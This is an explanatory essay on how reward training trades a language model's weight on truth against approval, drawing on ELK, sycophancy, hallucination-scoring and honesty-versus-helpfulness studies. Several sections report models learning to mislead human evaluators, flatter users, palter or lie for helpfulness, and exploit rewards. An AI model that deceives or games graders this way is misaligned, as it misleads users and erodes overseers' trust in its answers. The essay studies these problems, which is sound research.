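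| Weight on truth / beta | Weight on grader's belief / beta | True answer about mirrors | True answer about knuckles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 65% | 3% |

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more elaborate version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be confident of the answer.

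The training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Or it could produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

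Christiano and colleagues describe these as two procedures inside a network and don't mention weights. Judged by their outputs, though, the translator puts all the weight on truth, as far as the predictor has it right, and the simulator puts all the weight on what the grader believes. If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers on those cases and so have the same loss, which means the training data cannot favour either.

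Labelling mistakes favour the simulator over the translator. If people get 2 of 100 labels wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 100, while a perfect translator matches only 98. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, partly because it seems hard to obtain the translator even without them. Real graders also have systematic biases, which make the problem worse.

### Cases that would separate them

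To distinguish weight on truth from weight on the grader's belief, we need questions that the usual grader gets wrong and someone else can answer correctly. A doctor, for example, could supply the correct answer to the knuckle question. The two extreme models in the table differ by 62 percentage points on that question, so a modest number of such questions would tell them apart.

Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault's controls, tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A simulator of that observer gives the wrong answer, so training on the operator's label penalises it.

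Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample to their own proposal. A better simulator could check for all hundred weaknesses and conclude what a very thorough person would conclude. It would match the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but it could still be wrong about tampering that no person could understand. The new labels rule out one rival to truth but leave another that agrees with truth in every case people can construct. Checking every possibility would take too much computation in general, so they assume only that the simulator does as well as it can.

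Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, because translating an existing answer should be simpler than simulating a person. As Astral Codex Ten explains, this fails if the predictor describes the world atom by atom and translation becomes harder than simulation.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, held a competition in 2022 and received 197 proposals. In one, described in the Center's *ELK prize results*, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt. Once the screen is fast enough to rise between two camera frames, a simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while a translator's stays the same. Developers could penalise such jumps. But if the predictor stores its information as sentences, adding "not" barely changes the network's internal state while greatly changing the meaning, so the translator's answers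 would jump as well.

These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find one conceivable situation in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. Their argument shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee a direct translator, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

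In a small experiment, training did pick up a stand-in for truth. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined the newer, two-answer version of TruthfulQA and found that six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, identify it as true or false 68.9% of the time without the question. Negation is the most useful feature, which is partly to be expected, since the true reply to a question about a myth is often a denial.

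They then trained classifiers on the benchmark's answers, using the internal representations of nine existing models, and tested them on 131 new pairs. In these pairs, the false answer was longer and contained the negations and hedges, while the true one was a plain positive statement. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 pairs with naturally written answers, it scored 63.4%. It had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the style of a debunking.

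Namjoo and colleagues also removed the training pairs whose surface features most clearly revealed the true answer, keeping 476 of the 790. This raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, compared with an average of 24.2% for random sets of 476 pairs. Five of the nine classifiers showed statistically significant improvement. The classifiers learned from labels instead of rewards, so the experiment does not directly test the weights in a chatbot. Even after the cleaning, the Llama classifier did slightly worse than guessing on true answers that did not sound like the true answers in its training data.

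## What training does to the weight on truth

In the mirror example, the weights on truth and approval were given. In practice, they depend on how the model's answers are scored during training, and the scoring can unintentionally favour plausible falsehoods. Raters may prefer familiar text or answers that agree with them, or they may overlook errors, and a scoring rule may give no points for "I don't know".

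The exponential tilt predicts what training should do if researchers measure such a preference in the raters or get it from the scoring rule. If they instead fit a weight to the trained model, the formula only restates what they observed in that model.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer typical text, meaning text that a pretrained model finds likely. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as more truthful. They write the raters' reward as

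$$r(y) = r_{\text{task}}(y) + w_P \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is how well the answer does its job and $w_P$ is the weight on typicality. (They call this weight alpha.) As in the tempered and tilted distribution, a reward for log-probability raises the exponent on the reference model, here from 1 to $1 + w_P/\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + w_P/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{task}}(y)/\beta}$$

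In the mirror example, a truth weight of 2 times beta gave the true answer a probability of 65%. If raters also had a typicality weight of 0.57 times beta, the exponent would be 1.57 and the probability would fall to 46%. The same preference makes the true answer more likely when it is already the usual answer. If the reference model gave the true answer 80% of the time, an exponent of 1.57 would raise that to 90%, even if truth had no weight.

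The figure of 0.57 comes from ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The typicality weight was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

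These weights need to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before they go into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both mirror answers were seven tokens long, 0.57 would become 0.08, and the true answer's probability would then fall only from 65% to 62%. For answers of 100 tokens and a beta of 0.1, the exponent would be 1.06, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 were used directly.

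The estimate may also be too high because typical text is often clearer, and raters who reward clarity are not making a mistake. Answers with the same correctness rating may also differ in correctness, since raters can miss errors. In four other preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Those counts do not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the rater was GPT-4.

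The weight comes from raters, not from a trained model, so the raised exponent is a prediction about how trained models behave. The evidence for it is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment training, models gave answers that all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. This fits a raised exponent, but it does not show whether the remaining answer was the truth or the myth. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the distribution they should match, and that some model families lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning. That stage has no grader, so raters' preference for typical text cannot be acting through a reward there.

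Some losses of diversity also look too large for typicality to explain. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and on some prompts the gap in token scores was above 14, or odds of over a million to one. Raising a uniform distribution to any power leaves it uniform, so the reference model must already have given one option a higher probability. With an exponent of 1.57, reaching a gap of 14 would require odds of about 7,500 to one in the reference model. With a beta of 0.05 and a typicality weight of 0.57 for these very short answers, the exponent would be 12.4 and odds of three to one would be enough. Without knowing beta, we can't tell whether typicality explains the collapse.

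### Preferences inherited by the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so a pretrained model's habits can get into the reward without any help from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored its whole vocabulary as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored forms of "Love" highest.

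The difference held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training.

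They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. With a second dataset, the two came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair that another team trained with a different method had a striking gap after more than 630,000.

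If developers use the same base model for the chatbot and its reward model, the base model's leanings count twice, in the reference probabilities and in the reward. A superstition common in the pretraining text might be favoured twice in this way, but Christian and colleagues tested values, not truthfulness, so this is only a possibility. The exponential formula did not predict their result, because the reward is one of its inputs.

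### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Suppose that the user says they think a broken mirror brings bad luck before asking about it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which training on a reward makes agreement with such a user more common. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. (They use beta for the inverse of the beta used here.) The change in the probability of agreement is

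$$P_{\pi^*}(A = 1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A = 1) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

The covariance is positive if the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is higher among the reference model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. When $\beta$ is large, this is approximately the same as comparing their average rewards. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to make the covariance positive.

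For example, suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are flat and get 0, and the rest are warm and charming and get 3, so the average reward for agreement is only 0.3.

| Beta | Average of $e^{r/\beta}$, agreeing | Average of $e^{r/\beta}$, correcting | Probability of agreeing after training |
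|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.39 | 85% |

Every row uses the same grader. Training makes the model more truthful when the penalty for diverging from the reference model is strong, and more sycophantic when the penalty is weak.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction. This average can favour corrections even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get slightly more reward on average.

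Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, there will be more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

To see how common the gap is, they took questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar benchmarks and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user pushed back on the model's first answer.

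The next experiment used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Shapira and colleagues had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the formula's prediction could have failed if the gap in scores had been specific to that model's answers. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because the experiment used reward model scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers.

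A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the model it started from, even though corrections had the higher average reward on most of them. A count of prompts alone would have suggested less sycophancy, but the formula also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on the highest-scoring answers, so the result does not contradict it.

The formula also gives the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising. Developers would subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, in effect adding a component with a negative weight. The amount is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. In the last row of the table, the amount is 0.86, which brings agreement back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected result stays as close as possible to the original optimum, but they did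 not train a model with the correction. They also warn that any detector of agreement will make systematic errors, which the model could learn to exploit.

### When raters miss errors

Raters who want the truth may still approve a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such answers harder to catch. In the first task, reading comprehension, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one.

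The researchers used three rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated judgements about this kind of reading question, and another from a general reward model trained on users' votes between chatbots. The third gave a program 1 for passing the two easiest unit tests, which resembled the simple tests the students wrote for themselves. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but people approved more answers.

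| Reward used in training | Approval rose by | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong.

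These results are now much weaker evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, including inputs that had been cut short, among them about 35% of the programming prompts. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model. According to a fuller account of the critique, using the newer Llama 3.1 and making the setup slightly more realistic was enough to stop the model from exploiting the reward, though it still learned little. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy.

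The weighted-reward description could have predicted the original failure from the bug. A model that can't read the relevant passage has about a one-half chance of choosing correctly between two answers. Both answers then have the same expected truth reward, so no weight on truth can change its choice. Writing a persuasive argument still earns reward, so training can improve only the model's persuasiveness. In their LessWrong post, the critics say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates incentives to mislead people. The repaired experiment removes the main evidence that this happened in ordinary training on that task.

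*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. It introduces a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth, and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The tests included 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. RLHF made bullshit significantly worse, and asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

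Describing this as a fall in the weight on truth relative to approval only restates the result, because the weight is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For paltering, the description may also be wrong. A seller who mentions a car's new battery but not its worn brakes has said nothing false. A grader that checks each statement for truth would give that answer full marks, so a model could put a very large weight on truth, measured this way, and still palter.

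### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely because a fact like a birthday follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

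Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores $q$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. Guessing has an expected score of $q - c(1 - q)$, which is above zero when

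$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$, a grader can set the penalty $c$ to $t/(1 - t)$, because the right-hand side then equals $t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

The penalty leads a model to make fewer errors but abstain more often. For example, suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30.

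| Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Anyone who counts only right answers will rank the first row highest. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts. Developers use these benchmarks to compare models, so they influence training only indirectly, but many programmatic rewards use the same 1-or-0 scoring during training.

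The exponential tilt adds something to this argument, because the size of the incentive matters as well as its direction. For a model that weighs expected reward, the log-odds of guessing over abstaining are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{guess})}{\pi^*(\text{abstain})} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{guess})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{abstain})} + \frac{q - c(1 - q)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the model has learned only that Kalai was born in autumn, so any date it gives has about a 1 in 91 chance of being right. With no penalty for wrong answers and a beta of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of guessing by 1.12. For a question the model has an even chance of getting right, it multiplies them by 148. Scoring with 1 and 0 therefore encourages guesses with a reasonable chance of being right far more strongly than long shots, unless beta is close to zero. If models often make up birthdays after training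 with a moderate beta, the scoring probably explains less of this than the reference model's low rate of abstaining, or a tendency to answer that generalises from easier questions. With the same beta, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer would divide the odds of guessing the birthday by about 18,000.

This is the clearest prediction here. It comes from the scoring rule alone, and anyone can test it by changing the penalty. It also allows for a threshold different from the one the penalty implies. If the reference model answers nine times as often as it abstains, then with a penalty of 1 point and a beta of 0.1, the trained model is more likely to abstain than answer when its confidence is below 39%, rather than below the 50% that the penalty implies.

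*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured such a threshold in Gemma 27B. Without instructions about when to abstain, the model mostly answered unless its confidence was below 38.6%. An exact score-maximiser would behave this way if an error lost it 0.63 points. The trained model with the habit of answering would too, so we can't tell from the threshold what training rewarded. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model followed it only in part. A rise of 1 percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only 0.66 percentage points in the stated threshold, whereas it would offset a full point if the model followed the rule exactly.

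### Feedback that favours the truth

A grader can give 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, instead of penalising errors. The threshold is the same, because the expected score of a guess now has to exceed $t$ instead of 0, but the incentive is weaker. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty version scores right answers, abstentions and wrong answers 1, 0 and −9, while the credit version scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. The gaps between scores are ten times as large in the penalty version, so a developer who switched to the credit version would have to divide beta by ten to get the same model.

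Both versions reduce false statements by making a model say less, without giving it new knowledge. At a threshold of 90%, a badly informed model should abstain almost all the time. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt and checking a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds. A single model can then be best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model must be to score well.

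Ordinary preference training can make models more truthful too. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF, DPO and training on feedback from AI systems have all reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That fits the earlier contrast between the mirror and knuckle questions, since training on approval can overcome a common myth if most raters know it is false. It probably helps less with facts few raters could check, such as a stranger's birthday.

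The repaired reading experiment supports the same conclusion. Its reward model was trained on ordinary users' votes between chatbots, which weren't collected to measure truth, but accuracy still rose once the bugs were fixed. Wen and colleagues also ran a version of their own experiment that rewarded the model for correct answers. The model became more accurate, and when it was wrong, it misled the evaluators far less often than the models trained on imitations of human judgement.

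## Measuring the weights in real models

The typicality weight came from people's ratings, and the incentive to guess came from a scoring rule. Researchers have to infer a finished model's weights from its answers. The main attempts use a formula that cognitive scientists developed for human speakers.

### A speaker who weighs goals

The rational-speech-act model describes a speaker who chooses words by predicting what a listener will conclude from them. In its account of politeness, as summarised in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), the speaker trades off being accurate, making the listener feel good, and seeming both kind and honest. If the true state of affairs is $s$, the probability of saying $u$ is

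$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\alpha \sum_i \omega_i\, U_i(u, s)\right)$$

Each $U_i$ is a utility, such as informativeness, and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours utterances with a higher weighted total. It is unrelated to the exponent on the reference model, also called alpha. This speaker model is the exponential tilt with a beta of $1/\alpha$ and a reference model that gives every available utterance the same probability. The fitted weights therefore include any preference that a language model had before reward training.

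Suppose a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the speaker can say "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" fits only a one-star cake, while "not amazing" fits any cake with one to four stars. A listener who takes the words literally, and thinks all ratings equally likely beforehand, gives the true rating a probability of 1 after "terrible" and 1/4 after "not amazing". The informational utilities are the logarithms of these probabilities, 0 and −1.39. The social utility is the number of stars the listener expects, 1 for "terrible" and 2.5 for "not amazing". If the informational utility has weight $\phi$ and the social utility has weight $1 - \phi$, the log-odds that the speaker says "terrible" are $\alpha[1.39\phi - 1.5(1 - \phi)]$.

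| Weight on information | Probability of "terrible", alpha = 1 | Probability of "terrible", alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 2% |

Researchers fit the formula by finding the weights and the alpha that make the observed choices most probable. More elaborate versions include a listener who knows that speakers may be kind and therefore suspects that "not amazing" means something worse.

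### Honesty against helpfulness

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, applied the formula to a game about mushrooms. Every colour and pattern has a score between −2 and +2, and a mushroom's tastiness is the sum of its two scores. A tourist who doesn't know the scores will pick one of three mushrooms. The language model plays a guide who knows the scores and can send one message, such as "Spotted is worth +1". There are 30 possible messages, because each of the six colours and patterns can be paired with any of five values. A false message can still help the tourist, for instance by exaggerating the value of the best mushroom's spots.

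A true message earns 1 for honesty and a false one −1. Helpfulness is the average tastiness of the mushroom the tourist picks after hearing the message. The weight on helpfulness is lambda and the weight on honesty is 1 − lambda. Suppose a lie would lead the tourist to a mushroom 1 point tastier, on average, than the best true message would. The lie then has the higher total only if lambda exceeds 2/3, because lying lowers the honesty score by 2 points. So a lambda of 0.5 does not mean that the two values matter equally in any absolute sense.

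Liu and colleagues tested seven models, with and without an instruction to reason before answering.

| | Lambda, no reasoning → reasoning | True messages, no reasoning → reasoning | Bayes factor for a rise in lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 → 0.30 | 98% → 96% | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 → 0.32 | 100% → 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 → 0.35 | 100% → 100% | 12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 41% → 56% | 4 × 10⁶⁸ |
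| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.68 → 0.90 | 59% → 57% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 → 0.65 | 63% → 55% | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.50 → 0.85 | 91% → 57% | 1 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed messages are if reasoning raised lambda than if it left lambda unchanged. It is enormous for four of the seven models, while GPT-4's favours an unchanged lambda. Both hypotheses assume that the model follows the formula, so even a factor of 10¹⁸⁰ is not evidence for the formula itself.

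Lambda is also easy to misread because it measures only the weight of helpfulness relative to honesty. Llama 2 70B told the truth more often when it reasoned, even though its lambda rose. Its alpha also doubled from 1 to 2, so the multiplier on honesty, alpha × (1 − lambda), fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40, while the multiplier on helpfulness rose from 0.56 to 1.6. True messages are often helpful too, so a larger multiplier on helpfulness can produce more of them.

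RLHF had a similar effect. The versions of Llama and Mixtral with RLHF were more truthful and more helpful than the versions without it. Without reasoning, lambda rose for Llama and fell slightly for Mixtral, but alpha rose for both.

All seven models are now obsolete, so the numbers matter mainly as a demonstration of the method.

### Feedback on a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) applied a richer speaker model to newer systems in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They used 13 short scenes from an earlier study of people, in which someone asks for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars. The language model then answers with a letter to pick one of eight utterances, which are four descriptive words, such as "amazing", and their negations. They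 shuffled the options each time. They also asked each model separately whether each utterance was true of each rating, so that the fit would use the word meanings implied by that model's answers.

Their formula has three utilities. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the right number of stars, and social utility is the number of stars the listener expects. The speaker also aims to project a certain balance of honesty and kindness, $\phi$, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. Presentational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers this balance. The three weights $\omega$, rather than $\phi$, describe what actually drives the speaker's choice. They add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

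The fitted alphas averaged 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. An utterance whose total utility is 1 higher than another's is therefore between 34 and about 490 times as likely to be chosen. By default, the models favoured information.

Models that reasoned projected a more informative balance than models that didn't. Their $\phi$ was higher by 0.23 with low reasoning effort and by 0.21 with medium effort. The weight on information itself was also significantly higher for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models, but not for Google's. But each reasoning model was compared with a different model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or o4-mini with ChatGPT-4o, and the developers may have changed many other things between the two. Low and medium effort can be compared within the same model, and the difference in $\phi$ between them was not significant.

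Instructions had a larger effect. Murthy and colleagues told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. In the original study, people given these goals had fitted $\phi$ values of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.36, respectively. The language models' $\phi$ values moved in broadly the same directions, but much further. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, concludes that simple prompts can easily and drastically shift a model's values.

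The researchers also predicted that sycophancy would appear as a low $\phi$ and a high presentational weight, with low weights on information and on the listener's feelings. Such a speaker would prioritise seeming kind over being kind. All three model families showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The pattern became more pronounced with reasoning, with the largest change between no reasoning and low effort.

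I would treat this signature as a hypothesis for now. The models flattered because the researchers told them to, and the researchers note that models deliberately trained to be sycophantic have yet to be tested. The social and presentational weights may also be hard to separate. Calling a bad cake "amazing" raises the listener's estimate of the cake and is also what a purely kind speaker would say, so it scores well on both utilities.

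### What changed during training

Closed models come with no record of how their weights developed, so Murthy and colleagues also trained open ones. They used every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO), eight in all. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through one pass of preference training. The researchers fitted the weights at evenly spaced points along the way.

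Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of preference training. As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which stresses following instructions and truthfulness, led to a higher weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF, which stresses harmlessness, led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But the starting model mattered more than the data. Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower presentational weight than Llama, whatever the data or algorithm.

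The exponential tilt allows for this, since the reference model's log-odds remain in the formula. But the PPO runs used a beta of only 0.001, so at the optimum the starting model would hardly matter except where rewards were nearly equal. Its lasting influence suggests that one pass of training stopped well short of the optimum, or that the rewards were largely unrelated to multiple-choice questions about cakes. All four PPO runs did, however, end with a similar $\phi$ of about 0.7.

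Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the base model and its pretraining data. But both starting models had already been through their developers' instruction training, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from pretraining.

### How good is the fit?

Each prompt condition has five ratings and eight utterances, which gives 35 independent probabilities. The formula has four adjustable numbers (alpha, $\phi$ and two of the three weights) to match them, so it could have failed to fit.

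The mean squared error on answers held out from the fitting was 0.03 with the fitted parameter values and 0.06 with random ones, a highly significant difference. If those errors are averages over individual utterances, a typical predicted probability was off by about 17 percentage points with the fitted values and 24 with the random ones.

Random parameters are a weak baseline because they use the same formula with worse numbers. The comparison also favoured the fitted values, because the researchers drew the random alphas from a distribution with a mean of 2, in which only about 14% of draws reach 3.5, the lowest of the three fitted averages. Most of the random versions therefore spread their predictions too widely, and some of the fitted values' advantage may come simply from matching how concentrated the answers were.

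A better test would compare the weighted-reward description with a rival. The rival could be a speaker who picks whichever utterance is literally truest and ignores feelings, or a simple habit, such as softening any rating below three stars with "not". *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) made a similar comparison for British and American speakers by checking whether the best-fitting model needed a nonzero weight on kindness. Murthy and colleagues did not report such a comparison for language models.

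The held-out answers also came from the same instructions and reasoning settings as the fitted ones. The low error therefore shows that the weights carry over to other scenes and names, but it doesn't show that they predict behaviour under different instructions.

We also don't know whether the weights describe ordinary writing, because the models only chose letters. Murthy and colleagues tried to move to free text, but smaller models could not produce a set of alternative utterances that covered the whole range from one star to five, and the probabilities of the generated utterances were hard to use in the formula.

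Neither Liu et al. nor Murthy et al. tested models newer than April 2025, so their numbers may not hold for current ones. Replications of either study on models from 2026 are hard to find.

### Does a weight that moves belong to the model?

Even if an instruction to be kind can change a model's reward weights, they may still be the model's own. People's weights also changed with their instructions, and the theorem about exponential tilts applies to one prompt at a time, so it allows the weights to differ between prompts. Developers also reward models for following instructions, and a model whose weights stayed the same when a user asked for bluntness would be less useful.

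A weaker claim could still be useful, namely that each instruction gives the model a particular set of weights and that those weights hold across situations. The second and third experiments by Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. The model now had to choose between saying a given message and staying silent, first about mushrooms and then about houses and restaurant dishes with the same structure of scores. In one condition, the prompt stressed good outcomes for the listener and allowed lying. These are the lambdas when the models reasoned before answering:

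| | Instruction | Mushrooms | Houses | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Be helpful, lying allowed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | Neutral | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | Be helpful, lying allowed | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

GPT-4 Turbo fits the weaker claim very well. Someone who had measured its lambda on mushrooms could have predicted its behaviour on houses and dishes under either instruction. The same prediction for GPT-4 would have been badly wrong under the instruction to be helpful.

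The measured weight also changed with the form of the task. With reasoning, Mixtral Instruct had a lambda of 0.85 when it chose among 30 messages but 0.05 when it chose between one message and silence. The mushrooms were the same in both tasks, and so was the neutral instruction, which did not ask the model to care more about honesty. Part of the gap may come from how the formula scores silence, but a weight that is supposed to describe how a model trades honesty for helpfulness should stay about the same across both tasks.

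### Utilities from forced choices

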